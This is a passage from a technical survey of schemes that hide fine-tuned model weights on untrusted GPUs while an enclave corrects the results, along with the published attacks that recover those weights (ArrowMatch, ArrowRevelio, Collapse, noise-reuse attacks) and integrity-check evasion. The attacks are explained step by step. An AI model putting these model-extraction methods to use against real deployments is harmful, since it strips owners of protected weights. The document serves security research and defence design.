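The owner replaces each weight matrix W with a disguised matrix W̃ and loads W̃ into the GPU's memory. During inference, the enclave sends the GPU an input X and gets back XW̃. It uses its secrets to turn this into XW, applies the activation function or normalization, and prepares the next input.

Multiplication by weights makes up about 66 percent of a transformer's computation, and token-to-token products about 25 percent, according to *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025). The GPU does both, which leaves less than 8 percent for the enclave. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that running the whole model in an enclave on an ordinary processor can make it 50 times slower.

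The enclave also has to hide X, because otherwise the provider could compare the inputs of successive layers and solve linear equations for the weights between them. Systems usually add random noise to X. The next section covers what happens when they reuse that noise, as in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026).

Most of these papers assume that the attacker owns the device. The same problem arises on a provider's GPU server, because the provider also sees everything that leaves the enclave and can query the model through a user account. The main difference is that a data centre's GPUs may have their own protected mode, which a later section covers. The papers leave out such GPUs because few devices have them.

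The designers want the disguised weights to give an attacker no advantage over someone who can only send queries. They don't try to stop attackers from training a surrogate on the model's answers, so the test is whether having the disguised weights helps an attacker build a better one. If it does, the disguise has leaked useful information.

### Four building blocks

The disguise has to take little computation to undo. Zhou and colleagues found that the main schemes use only four operations. They timed each one on a 768 × 768 layer of BERT-Base, a small language model, with 768 tokens.

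| Building block | What the GPU holds | What the enclave does to the result | Time in the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | WΠ, the columns in a secret order | Restores the order | 4.1 ms |
| Scaling | WD, each column multiplied by a secret number | Divides each column by its number | 0.9 ms |
| Sparse mask | W + S, where S is almost entirely zeros | Subtracts XS | 7.4 ms |
| Low-rank mask | W + ABᵀ, where A and B have only r columns | Subtracts (XA)Bᵀ | 3.1 ms for r = 1, 9.5 ms for r = 4 |

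The low-rank mask changes every entry of W, but the enclave avoids multiplying by a full-sized matrix by computing XA, which has only r columns, and then multiplying the result by Bᵀ. With r = 1, this takes about 0.3 percent of the arithmetic needed for XW. However, the mask's columns all lie in the same r-dimensional subspace, which became its main weakness.

SOTER (2022) uses the simplest form of scaling, multiplying a whole layer by one secret number that it changes periodically. TSQP (2025), designed for models with low-precision weights, combines scaling with training that makes the exposed weights look different from the originals. NNSplitter (2023) uses a sparse mask that changes about 0.002 percent of the weights.

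*TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reorders the attention weights of layer i with a secret permutation πᵢ, so that the GPU holds πᵢᵀW_q, πᵢᵀW_k, πᵢᵀW_v and W_oπᵢ. These are the formulas of STIP's first version, except that every layer has its own permutation. The output of one layer is therefore in the wrong order for the next, and the GPU can't connect the layers without the enclave. In the feed-forward step, the enclave adds one-time noise to the hidden units and sends them to the GPU for the second matrix multiplication. It then removes the noise and puts the result in the order that the next layer needs.

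In *LoRO* (2025), Xiong, Sun and colleagues showed that weights disguised by earlier schemes stayed statistically close to those of the public base model, and they added a low-rank mask that covers every weight. In their tests, inference took 1.49 times as long as without protection, compared with 112 times for a model run entirely in the enclave. They also found that a thief's surrogate model reached 0.94 times the baseline accuracy, compared with at least 3.37 times under earlier schemes.

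ShadowNet (2023), which protects image-recognition networks, combines permutation and scaling with a dense random mask. Correcting for a dense mask takes a lot of computation, so ShadowNet has the GPU do it instead of the enclave, which requires giving the GPU information about the mask.

### Subtracting ShadowNet's masks

Zhang and colleagues broke ShadowNet with subtraction. The weights of an image network form small vectors called filters. ShadowNet's GPU memory contains masked filters and bare masks, mixed together in a secret order. If a filter is (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) and its mask is (6, −9, 4), the memory contains both (6.3, −9.2, 4.1) and (6, −9, 4), and subtracting the second from the first gives the filter.

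The attacker can find which vectors belong together by subtracting every vector from every other and measuring how much the entries of each result vary. The entries vary a lot if the two masks differ, because random noise remains, but are as small as ordinary weights if the masks cancel. Some of these small results are differences between two filters that share a mask, and the attacker can easily discard them.

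This gives all the filters but not their order. The attacker then finds the nearest filter to each one in the same layer of the public base model and assigns it that filter's position. This placed more than 95 percent of the filters correctly. After some training on queried data, the stolen copy of a ResNet-34 image classifier reached 91.03 percent accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test. An attacker who had the unprotected weights reached 91.05 percent, and one who could only send queries reached 12.07 percent.

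SOTER did little better in the same study. Across two networks and four datasets, surrogates stolen from it were on average 4.87 times as accurate as those built from queries alone, compared with 5.01 times for unprotected weights. Zhang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning spreads private information throughout a model, so no choice of layers to protect is reliably safe. They proposed leaving the public base model on the GPU unchanged and training small private additions that never leave the enclave, a way of withholding weights that a later section covers.

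### Directions survive permutation and scaling

ArrowMatch, the attack in *Game of Arrows*, works on any scheme that only reorders and rescales columns. It relies on the columns keeping nearly the same directions as in the public base model, as in the first section's example.

Take a matrix with three columns of three numbers each:

```
Public base model:   (3, 0, 1)      (0, 2, 1)    (1, 1, -2)
Private model:       (3.1, 0, 0.9)  (0, 2.1, 1)  (0.9, 0.9, -1.9)
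```

The owner doubles the first private column and moves it to the end, so the GPU receives:

```
(0, 2.1, 1)    (0.9, 0.9, -1.9)    (6.2, 0, 1.8)
```

The provider computes the cosine between each received column and each public one. All three correct pairs score above 0.999 and no wrong pair scores above 0.17, so the provider can recover the column order. To estimate the last column's scale factor, the provider divides the column's length, 6.46, by that of its public match, 3.16, and gets 2.04, close to the true factor of 2. A little training on answers from the model corrects the remaining errors.

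Wang and colleagues tested ArrowMatch on five disguises, using versions of BERT, GPT-2 and the image model ViT. It recovered over 98 percent of the matches. The surrogates were on average 1.67 times as accurate as those trained without the disguised weights, and fully exposed weights would have raised this only to 1.70.

### ArrowCloak's shared mask

Wang and colleagues designed ArrowCloak to hide the directions as well. The enclave combines the private columns w₁, …, wₙ into one secret vector, v = k₁w₁ + … + kₙwₙ, using random coefficients kᵢ. It then replaces each column wᵢ with pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv, where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers, and shuffles the columns. The building blocks used here are a permutation, a scaling and a mask of rank one.

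In the example, let v be the sum of the three private columns, (4, 3, 0). The owner doubles the first column and adds 2v, adds 4v to the second and 3v to the third, and moves the first column to the end again. The GPU now holds:

```
(16, 14.1, 1)    (12.9, 9.9, -1.9)    (14.2, 6, 1.8)
```

All three now point roughly in the direction of v. Each is closest to the first public column, with cosines of 0.73, 0.71 and 0.90, so picking the nearest public column no longer works.

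The enclave can still correct the results with little computation. For the input (1, 1, 1), the GPU returns 22 for the last column. The enclave multiplies the input by v once to get 7, then subtracts 2 × 7 from 22 and divides by 2. This gives 4, the correct result for the first private column, since 3.1 + 0 + 0.9 = 4. The enclave reuses the 7 for every other column.

ArrowMatch did only about 10 percent better against ArrowCloak than an attack without any weights. On a machine with an Intel SGX enclave, ArrowCloak ran 2.83 times as fast as a model kept entirely in the enclave. In the prototype built by Zhou and colleagues, one BERT-Base block took 923 milliseconds with ArrowCloak, and the GPU computed for only about 6 of those. Most of the rest went on moving data in and out of the enclave and correcting the results, which probably explains why the speedup is modest for a method meant to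 use the GPU.

### ArrowRevelio removes the mask

ArrowCloak hides the direction of each column by adding the same direction to every column. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker can identify this shared direction and remove it. Their attack, ArrowRevelio, needs only the disguised weights and the public base model, without queries or training data.

The attacker first has to find v. Different multiples of v make the columns vary much more along v than in any other direction. To estimate this direction, the attacker subtracts the average column from each column and applies singular value decomposition, which finds the direction in which the columns vary most. Three columns are too few for this to work reliably, but real matrices have hundreds or thousands. In BERT, GPT-2 and ViT, the estimate was never more than 0.032 degrees from the true direction.

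The attacker then ignores everything that lies along v. In the example, this leaves two coordinates per column, measured along (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are both perpendicular to v:

```
Public columns:     (-1.8, 1)    (1.6, 1)        (0.2, -2)
Disguised columns:  (1.68, 1)    (0.18, -1.9)    (-3.72, 1.8)
```

With the mask gone, the matches are obvious again. The first disguised column matches the second public one, the second matches the third, and the third matches the first. All three correct pairs have cosines above 0.998, and all the wrong pairs have negative cosines. On real models, ArrowRevelio uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the best matching of all the columns at once.

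Finally, the attacker estimates each column's scale and mask by finding the multiples of the public column and of v that best reproduce the disguised column. For the last column, this gives a scale of 2.004. Subtracting the estimated mask and dividing by the scale gives (3.03, −0.05, 0.90). The true private column is (3.1, 0, 0.9) and the public one is (3, 0, 1). The attack recovers the private column's third number, 0.9, which differs from the public value of 1. Along v, it can't separate the private weights from the mask, so its estimate there matches the public model's value.

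| Model and task | Permutation recovered | Score of private model | Score of recovered model | Same output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, image classification | 99.95% | 92.37 | 90.78 | 94.39% |
| BERT, sentiment | 100% | 91.63 | 91.86 | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, sentiment | 100% | 90.83 | 91.06 | 97.94% |
| ViT, medical image segmentation | 99.92% | 89.61 | 87.58 | 98.35% |

ArrowRevelio also recovered the whole permutation for two fine-tuned versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. The recovered models' pictures had the same main subjects as the originals but different accessories, backgrounds and outlines. The attack on BERT took 11.5 seconds on one GPU. All these models are small by current standards, but the analysis suggests that v is easier to find in wider matrices.

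The attack needs the right public model. When Liu and colleagues substituted an independently trained GPT-2, the attack recovered only 0.09 percent of the permutation. This gives the owner little protection if the base is public, because the attacker can try every candidate of the right shape and see which one's columns match most clearly. A score based on that match was 0.80 for the correct base and 0.009 for the wrong one.

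### More mask directions

An obvious fix is to use more than one shared direction. With a mask of rank r, the enclave adds a different mixture of r secret vectors to each column. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT, masking its columns in a 768-dimensional space. The last column of the table compares the amount of arithmetic the enclave needs for its correction with the amount it would need to do all the protected multiplications itself.

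| Mask rank | Permutation recovered | Same output as private model | Enclave's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The attacker can work out the mask's rank from the singular values, which measure the variation in each direction and drop sharply after the last mask direction. This method gave the correct rank in all 72 layers at every setting. Even at rank 512, the attacker can recover the permutation, because 256 dimensions remain free of the mask, enough to match the columns.

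The recovered model gets worse because the attacker learns nothing about the private weights within the masked dimensions. At rank 512, these make up two thirds of the space, and the recovered model agrees with the original about half the time on a task with two possible answers, which is roughly chance. But at that rank, the correction takes as much arithmetic as the multiplications it was meant to replace. Rank 256 halves the enclave's arithmetic, but the 74 percent agreement there is for an attacker who does no training. An attacker who also trained the recovered model on a few hundred answers would probably do better.

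### Why the LWE argument fails

Wang and colleagues had argued that recovering ArrowCloak's weights amounts to solving Learning with Errors. They started from an equation that is always true:

W_pre = W_obf G + (W_pre − W_vic)

W_pre is the public matrix, W_obf is the disguised matrix, W_vic is the private matrix, and G is the secret matrix that undoes the disguise. An LWE problem has the form b = As + e, where the matrix A contains the known vectors. The equation seems to fit if W_pre is b, W_obf is A, G is s and the change made by fine-tuning is e.

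The resemblance doesn't prove that the problem is hard. As the first section explained, a proof would have to reduce LWE to ArrowCloak's problem, not the reverse. Liu and colleagues found two further errors.

The first problem is in the arithmetic. LWE uses whole numbers modulo q, so the argument multiplies every matrix by the same large factor and rounds the results. The equation then no longer holds. Suppose the factor is 100 and one of the products is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The inputs become 50 and 40, and their product is 2,000, but 0.2 becomes 20. The two sides differ by a factor of 100, and reducing them modulo q doesn't fix that. The published argument doesn't rescale the product or account for the rounding errors, and a valid version would have to do both.

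The second concerns randomness. In standard LWE, A is uniformly random and the errors are independent of it. In ArrowCloak, the disguised matrix and the fine-tuning change both depend on the private weights, and the permutation, scaling and mask give G a special structure. The designers checked only whether the fine-tuning changes looked like Gaussian noise of sufficient size. Liu and colleagues repeated the check and found that the changes were large enough in every layer but looked Gaussian in only 1 of 48 ViT layers and none of the Stable Diffusion layers. BERT passed in all 73 layers, but ArrowRevelio still recovered its entire permutation, so Gaussian errors of sufficient size did not protect it.

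The designers of MOSAIC, a masking scheme in the next section, independently criticized the LWE argument in July 2026 but didn't attack ArrowCloak itself.

### Collapse and the danger of changing keys

Several of these schemes regularly replace their secret permutations, scale factors and masks, so that an attacker can't accumulate observations under one key. Each change puts a new disguised version of the same weights on the GPU. Zhou and colleagues showed that an attacker can combine these versions. Their attack, Collapse, targets the scheme (W + S + L)DΠ, which uses all four building blocks: a sparse mask S, a low-rank mask L, a scaling D and a permutation Π. They proved that any efficient combination of the four can be written in this form, however many times a designer applies them. In the main attack, L, D and Π change between versions, while S stays the same.

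The attacker first has to work out which columns in two versions come from the same original column, which it can do by counting the dimensions that columns from both versions span together. Suppose each version has a mask of rank 2, and the attacker takes 32 columns from each. If both sets come from the same 32 original columns, the 64 vectors span only 36 dimensions, 32 for the originals and 2 for each mask. If one column doesn't match, they span 37, so the attacker can tell how many columns the sets have in common. The attacker swaps columns until the sets match completely, pairs up their columns by removing one from each set at a time, and then extends the matching to the rest of the matrix.

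The next step uses four matched versions to remove the masks. The attacker finds the directions used by the masks of the first two versions, then those used by the masks of the other two. Each pair shows the weights clearly except in its own mask directions, and because those directions differ between the pairs, the attacker can fill in the parts missing from one pair using the other. ArrowRevelio works from a single version, so it has to use the public model's values in the masked directions. Changing the keys removes this limitation.

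Neither step uses the public base model, so frequent key changes would also expose the masks of a model trained from scratch. Only the order and scale of its columns, and any sparse mask, would stay secret. Collapse uses the public model in the last stage, where it matches directions as ArrowMatch does, replaces entries that appear to have a sparse mask, and trains the result on a small amount of labelled data.

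The tests covered BERT, ViT and two Qwen2.5 language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy over ten combinations of model and task. In the simple attack, the attacker loads the disguised weights into a model and trains it.

| Scheme | Simple attack | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 39.6% | 90.5% |
| LoRO | 41.1% | 90.6% |
| TSQP | 40.5% | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | 41.0% | 90.6% |
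| ArrowCloak | 41.0% | 90.3% |
| All four building blocks | 39.7% | 90.0% |

An attacker with the unprotected weights reached 91.1 percent, and one who trained the public base model without using the disguised weights reached 62.5 percent. The simple attack therefore does worse than ignoring the disguised weights. Li and colleagues used this kind of attack to evaluate TransLinkGuard, and STIP's fine-tuning test was similar. The table shows how misleading such tests can be, since an attack that took account of how the scheme worked recovered almost everything from the same disguised weights.

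Keeping the same key forever doesn't help either, because ArrowRevelio needs only one version. An owner could use a mask of very high rank, which would also defeat the dimension counting in Collapse, but the enclave would then have to do most of the computation. Zhou and colleagues also outline an attack on schemes that change the sparse mask as well, but they report no results for it.

### The replies and how well researchers have tested them

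In all the broken schemes, each disguised column is a changed copy of one original column. The newer proposals mix columns together. GroupCover did this in 2024 by combining groups of columns, which makes the enclave do much more work. It chose the groups by how close the columns were to one another, and Zhou and colleagues point out that an attacker may therefore be able to infer the groups from the public base model.

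Their own proposal mixes columns in random pairs, so each column on the GPU is a combination of two original columns. The enclave undoes the mixing with a few multiplications and additions per number. A second operation mixes the rows in the same way and changes the input X to match. With both operations and the earlier masks, a BERT block took 903 milliseconds, slightly less than with ArrowCloak.

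Against this defence, Collapse produced surrogates with an average accuracy of 62.2 percent, about the same as surrogates built without the disguised weights. For the smaller Qwen model on a sentiment task, though, the surrogate was still 1.31 times as accurate as one built without them. More importantly, Collapse was not adapted to the new defence. It looks for copies of single columns, and the new defence has none. Part of ArrowRevelio may still work, because mixing rows and columns doesn't increase the rank of a mask, so the shared directions should still be visible. The attacker would then need a new way to match mixed columns to the public model.

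*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each weight matrix on both sides by dense random matrices, so the GPU holds Q₁⁻¹WQ₂. The random matrices of neighbouring layers cancel, as the permutations do in STIP, and the enclave only has to disguise the input and restore the output. Activation functions such as ReLU don't work on randomly mixed numbers, so before each one the GPU uses matrices prepared by the enclave to turn the mixing into a shuffle inside a larger matrix. It then applies the function and restores the mixing. Inference takes 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as it does without protection, but is 8 to 9 times faster than running the model in the enclave.

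Mao and colleagues present a proof that the disguised weights contain no information about the originals. They discuss ArrowMatch and the attack on ShadowNet but don't run either, arguing from the proof and from plots of the weights' distributions that such attacks must fail. The proof covers one matrix at a time, and they assume that combining the layers reveals nothing more. Amulet's formulas for attention contradict this assumption. The GPU holds the value matrices as N⁻¹W_vS and the output matrix as S⁻¹W_oN. If the provider multiplies the two, S cancels and leaves N⁻¹W_vW_oN. This has the same eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterize a matrix, as the private product W_vW_o. The provider could compare them with the eigenvalues of public models to look for the base model. This doesn't recover the weights, but it shows that the claim of zero leakage is wrong for a transformer.

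*SLIM*, which Wang, Guan and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is the most recent proposal. It uses reflections to mix small groups of weight vectors and combines this with random permutations. The disguise carries over from layer to layer, so the GPU needs the enclave less often, and the system runs up to 13.8 times as fast as earlier disguises. The paper's summary reports "robust security guarantees" but doesn't name the attacks behind that assessment. Reflections and permutations leave the singular values of a matrix unchanged, so unless SLIM also alters the weights otherwise, a provider could compare these values with those of public models too.

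## Random masks on outsourced multiplications: reuse attacks and MOSAIC

Most of the disguises in the previous section leave some trace of the original weights, such as their directions or singular values. To mask the weights W uniformly at random instead, the owner converts them to whole numbers modulo a large prime, draws each entry of a matrix R of the same size uniformly at random modulo that prime, and gives the GPU W + R. Like a single secret share, W + R reveals nothing about W, however much computing power the provider has.

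Converting a model to whole numbers reduces its accuracy only slightly. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) converted three large public models so that users could run them on untrusted servers without revealing their prompts, and the models' perplexity changed by at most 0.2 percent. Removing the mask afterwards is harder.

### The cost of fresh noise

The last feed-forward matrix in each layer of LLaMA-3 8B has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns, or 58.7 million weights. To process one token, the GPU multiplies the input x by the masked matrix W + R, which takes 58.7 million multiplications, and returns xW + xR. The enclave then has to compute xR in order to subtract it, which takes another 58.7 million multiplications, so outsourcing saves it nothing. It can't compute xR in advance because x depends on the prompt.

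A mask on the input avoids that last problem. The enclave adds a random vector m to x, the GPU returns xW + mW, and the enclave subtracts mW, which doesn't depend on the prompt. The mask hides the input but not the weights, so schemes such as TransLinkGuard combine it with a disguise for W.

Merbaum and colleagues explain that Slalom, an early system with input masks, computes mW in advance. This moves the work to a less busy time but doesn't reduce it, because every token needs a new m, and each new m requires 58.7 million multiplications. Storing m and mW at 4 bytes per number also takes 74 KB per token for this one matrix. A stock for 1,000 tokens would take 2.4 GB across the model's 32 layers.

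In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, published in February 2026, Saini, Jiang and Liu timed drawing m and computing mW on the spot instead. This took over 70 milliseconds per layer for LLaMA-3 8B, or more than two seconds per token. It would take nearly a second per layer for LLaMA-3.1 405B. They put its total at up to 32 seconds per token, but that corresponds to 32 layers. The model has 126, so about two minutes is more realistic.

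### A small stock of noise vectors

A common shortcut is to prepare a few noise vectors once and reuse them in new combinations. At startup, the enclave draws K random vectors n₁, …, n_K and computes n₁W, …, n_KW. For each token, it draws K random coefficients and uses them to combine the noise vectors into m. Applying the same coefficients to the prepared products gives mW. With K = 10, computing m and mW this way takes 184,320 multiplications per token, compared with 58.7 million for multiplying m by W directly.

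Saini and colleagues compared the two methods on LLaMA-3 8B, using an Intel SGX enclave and an A100 GPU for the whole-model timings.

| | Fresh noise on the spot | Ten stored vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per layer | 224 MB | 0.7 MB |
| Time per layer to compute mW | 70 ms | 0.23 ms |
| Time to first token, 128-token prompt | 187 s | 3.61 s |
| Tokens per second, eight prompts at once | 0.5 | 18.6 |

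Each input gets a new mask, but all masks made this way are combinations of the same ten vectors, so they lie in a 10-dimensional subspace of a 14,336-dimensional space.

### Learning the noise and cancelling it

Saini and colleagues used this weakness against a version of TransLinkGuard. In that scheme's feed-forward step, the enclave sends the GPU (a + m)ρ, where a is the vector of hidden units, m is the noise and ρ is a secret permutation. The original design calls for one-time noise, but they argue that a large language model would be too slow without a stored stock of noise, so they simulated the protocol with one. Their attack breaks that version but wouldn't work against one-time noise.

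An attacking provider controls the GPU, so it can choose what the enclave receives. Suppose there are three hidden units, the enclave has only one noise vector in stock, and the permutation moves the first number to the end. The provider sends (0, 0, 0) twice and gets back (2, 6, 4) and (5, 15, 10). Because the inputs are zeros, these replies are pure noise. Both are multiples of (1, 3, 2), so the provider now knows that the noise always lies along that direction.

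Next, it sends (1, 0, 0) and gets back (4, 12, 9). This reply contains the 1 in an unknown position, plus noise that is a multiple of (1, 3, 2). Subtracting 1 from the first number leaves (3, 12, 9), and subtracting it from the second leaves (4, 11, 9), neither of which is a multiple of (1, 3, 2). Subtracting it from the third leaves (4, 12, 8), which is four times (1, 3, 2), so the permutation moves the first number to third place.

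On a real layer, the provider first collects slightly more than K replies to a vector of zeros. From these it computes a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the noise. It then builds the filter C = I − QQᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, so that multiplying any noise vector by C gives zero. Next, the provider sends 14,336 vectors, each with a single 1 in a different place. After filtering, each reply equals one column of C, and that column's number is the position to which the permutation moved the 1.

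Once the provider knows ρ, it can restore the order of the last feed-forward matrix. The same procedure then gives it the permutation for the next layer, which it can use to recover that layer's attention matrices and other feed-forward matrices. It gets the first permutation from the shuffled token embeddings that enter the model, so it can work through the layers one after another.

| Model | Hidden units | Queries per layer | Time per layer |
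|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,336 | 14,346 | 6.2 min |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 21,514 | 14.3 min |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,672 | 28,682 | 25.4 min |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,248 | 53,258 | 100.7 min |

These times are for a single processor thread. At this rate, all the layers would take a little over three hours for the 8-billion-parameter model and about nine days for the largest model. The reconstructed LLaMA-3 8B scored 82.34 percent on the mathematics test GSM8K, the same as the original. Without the enclave, it ran 13 times as fast as the protected version.

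The provider doesn't need to know K, because it can keep collecting noise until new replies are always combinations of earlier ones, and the number collected by then is K. Combining a random subset of the stored vectors each time doesn't prevent the attack, because the noise stays in the same subspace. In the tests, the attacker just needed more samples. A larger K made the attack take proportionally longer, but it still succeeded every time.

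No stock of this kind can be both safe and useful. It would have to fill the whole space to leave the filter nothing to work with. For the LLaMA-3 8B matrix, the enclave would already do more arithmetic with 3,186 stored vectors than by multiplying directly, and the noise would still leave over 11,000 dimensions uncovered.

Rejecting vectors of zeros probably wouldn't help either. The provider knows the vectors of hidden units it passes to the enclave during normal use. Once it has slightly more than 14,336 of them, some weighted sums of these vectors must equal zero, and the same weighted sums of the enclave's replies are pure noise. If the hidden units vary enough, a semi-honest provider could learn the noise from ordinary traffic and work out the permutation from the same data. A few long conversations would supply enough tokens.

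Unlike ArrowMatch and ArrowRevelio, the attack also works without a public base model, so an owner who trained from scratch is just as exposed as one who fine-tuned open weights.

Reusing vectors also defeats the integrity checks in SOTER and TSQP. To catch a GPU that returns false results, their enclaves mix the real data with test inputs that have known answers. Each test input is a new combination of the same stored vectors (ten in SOTER). The provider can record two separate batches of traffic and compute the subspace they share. The real data differ from batch to batch, so the shared subspace is that of the test inputs. The provider can then recognize each test, answer it correctly and falsify everything else. Saini and colleagues showed this in simulations with normally distributed data. The attack puts the weights at risk because the provider can send the enclave false results, chosen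 to extract secrets, without setting off the checks.

### How much a low-rank mask can hide

LoRO and ArrowCloak apply low-rank masks to the weights themselves. *Low-Rank Masking for Single-Server Matrix Multiplication* (Cohen, D'Oliveira and Sprintson, 2026) works out how much such masks can hide from a server with unlimited computing power.

Random masks hide a great deal if the secret matrix is itself uniformly random. For example, if each entry is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a server that sees the matrix under a random mask of rank 10 can guess any given entry with less than 50.05 percent accuracy. Any fixed set of masked rows looks almost random if it has clearly fewer rows than the mask's rank. The masked matrix does leak how larger sets of rows relate to one another.

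Real weights are far from uniformly random. Anyone who sees W + R and knows that R has rank r can rule out every candidate for W that differs from W + R by a matrix of rank higher than r. If only one of the remaining candidates is plausible, the server has found the weights. Cohen and colleagues extend their bound to this case, but it weakens very quickly. If a public base model reveals only one bit of each entry in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 31-bit numbers, the bound on the server's advantage grows by a factor of 2 to the power of 8.4 million. Even a mask of nearly full rank reduces it by a factor of only about 2 to the power of 127,000, so the bound no longer limits anything. This leaves no statistical reason to trust low-rank masks on fine-tuned weights. It doesn't prove that an attack exists, but ArrowRevelio is an attack of this kind.

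### Low-rank masks with added noise

Adding a little noise can make a low-rank mask look uniformly random to anyone with realistic computing power. The owner sets R = AS + E modulo q, where A is a random matrix with only r columns, S is a secret random matrix with r rows, and E contains small random errors. Each column of R is an LWE problem whose secret is the matching column of S. If LWE is hard, nobody can distinguish R from uniformly random numbers without knowing S, so W + R hides W almost as well as a true one-time mask, even if the provider has the public base model.

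The enclave can still remove nearly all of the mask with little computation by subtracting (xA)S, as it would for any low-rank mask. That leaves xW + xE. Removing xE would take much more computation, so the enclave leaves it in and the answer is slightly wrong.

Suppose q = 1009 and W is a single column with the weights 5 and 3. The owner multiplies them by ten, which gives 50 and 30, so that the noise will be small in comparison. It draws A = (123, 456), S = 789 and the errors 1 and −1. Modulo 1009, 123 × 789 is 183 and 456 × 789 is 580. The GPU receives:

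```
50 + 183 + 1 = 234
30 + 580 - 1 = 609
```

For the input (2, 1), the GPU computes 2 × 234 + 609 = 1,077, which is 68 modulo 1009. The enclave computes 2 × 123 + 456 = 702 and multiplies it by 789, which gives 946 modulo 1009. Subtracting 946 from 68 gives −878, which is 131 modulo 1009. Dividing by ten gives 13.1, close to the correct answer of 13. This example has only one secret number, so anyone could break it by trying all 1,009 possibilities.

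Encryption schemes that use LWE with 32-bit numbers often set r to about 1,000. With r = 1,024, the enclave would need 18.9 million multiplications for the LLaMA-3 8B matrix, about a third of the work of multiplying directly. This fraction shrinks as the matrix grows, and would be 8 percent for the corresponding matrix in LLaMA-3.1 405B.

ArrowCloak's mask has no such independent noise, which is one reason its LWE argument fails. According to Liu and colleagues, MOSAIC's designers substituted fresh Gaussian noise for the fine-tuning changes that ArrowCloak uses in place of the noise, and found that the results were distinguishable.

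### Sparse combinations of many vectors

Learning Parity with Noise (LPN) is a related problem in which most of the equations are exact and a few contain completely random errors. Maverick uses a version of it to mask inputs. The client randomly picks a few vectors from a public matrix G, which contains more vectors than the input has coordinates. It combines them with random coefficients and adds the result to the input as a mask. Because the system has already multiplied every vector in G by W, the client can compute the mask's product with W by combining the matching products.

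This resembles the insecure stock of noise vectors, but the vectors in G span the whole space, so no filter can cancel them without cancelling the input too. An attacker would have to work out which few vectors the client combined, and LPN is the assumption that this is infeasible. The prepared products take up more storage than W. In Maverick, the products can be public because the models are. An owner with secret weights would have to keep the products secret too, because anyone who knows G can compute W from them.

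A follow-up to Slalom also builds fresh masks from reusable public vectors. Merbaum and colleagues show that one version of it can leak linear information about the client's input, despite the privacy claimed for it.

This table compares the methods for the LLaMA-3 8B matrix.

| Mask | Enclave's multiplications per token | Preparation and storage | Secrecy of what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise on the input, computed on the spot | 58.7 million | The whole matrix, 224 MB | Unconditional |
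| Fresh noise on the input, prepared in advance | None | 58.7 million multiplications and 74 KB for every token | Unconditional if the enclave uses each mask once |
| Ten stored noise vectors on the input | 184,320 | 0.7 MB, prepared once | Broken with 14,346 queries |
| LWE mask on the weights, r = 1,024 | 18.9 million | 17 MB for S, prepared once | Depends on LWE |

A "trapdoored matrix" looks random, but anyone with the secret key can multiply by it quickly. In *Practical Secure Delegated Linear Algebra with Trapdoored Matrices* (2025), Braverman and Newman proposed using these matrices to outsource linear algebra. In *Encrypted Matrix-Vector Products from Secret Dual Codes* (2025), Benhamouda et al. use secret error-correcting codes to hide a matrix from the single server that stores it. They argue that standard homomorphic encryption would be impractical for very large matrices.

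Researchers are still looking for constructions that need less computation. *Optimal Marginal Mixing for Transvection-Based Trapdoored Matrices over Large Fields* (2026) studies matrices built from a sequence of steps, each of which adds a random multiple of one coordinate to another. Multiplying by such a matrix and undoing the multiplication are equally fast, but researchers still have to assume that a short sequence is enough to make the matrix look random.

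### MOSAIC

MOSAIC, published in July 2026, applies these ideas to large language models and hides both the weights and the activations. Cohen and colleagues describe its masks as low-rank factors plus noise, which matches the form AS + E. According to Merbaum and colleagues, MOSAIC's security depends on LWE and LPN. The trusted component, a GPU running in an enclave, sends the model's linear operations to untrusted GPUs in the same data centre.

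If these assumptions hold, a provider that opens a user account should gain only the answers that any user gets, because the mask on the weights stays secure even if the provider knows every prompt. MOSAIC is much stronger in this respect than STIP, where one user's secrets give the provider a working copy of the model. But MOSAIC doesn't check the untrusted GPUs' results, so a provider could falsify them without the enclave detecting it.

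Merbaum and colleagues tested MOSAIC on Qwen2.5-72B, a model with about 73 billion weights, using one trusted and three untrusted H200 GPUs. The masked weights took up about 290 GB, or 4 bytes each, twice as much as in the usual 16-bit format. Two H200s hold only 282 GB, so the weights needed a third. Each generated token took 43 milliseconds on the trusted GPU and 479 on the untrusted ones. If these steps run one after the other, MOSAIC generates about two tokens per second, which is slower than most people read.

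With a single untrusted GPU, Maverick generated tokens 10 to 12 times as fast as MOSAIC and processed prompts 2.6 to 4.8 times as fast. These figures don't measure how much hiding the weights slows inference, because they leave out the time Maverick spent preparing its masks, whereas MOSAIC made its masks while answering the request. They also come from a competing system's designers.

MOSAIC's accuracy is harder to judge. Every outsourced multiplication adds Gaussian noise to the result, and there is a small chance that a large error will ruin a result entirely. A notice on zkSecurity's news site reports that MOSAIC matched ordinary 16-bit inference on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A comment there objects that one test with a large model can hide small errors, and that long outputs would reveal more. The objection seems fair, because noise changes the text only when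 it changes which token is chosen, and a long answer gives it many more chances to do so.

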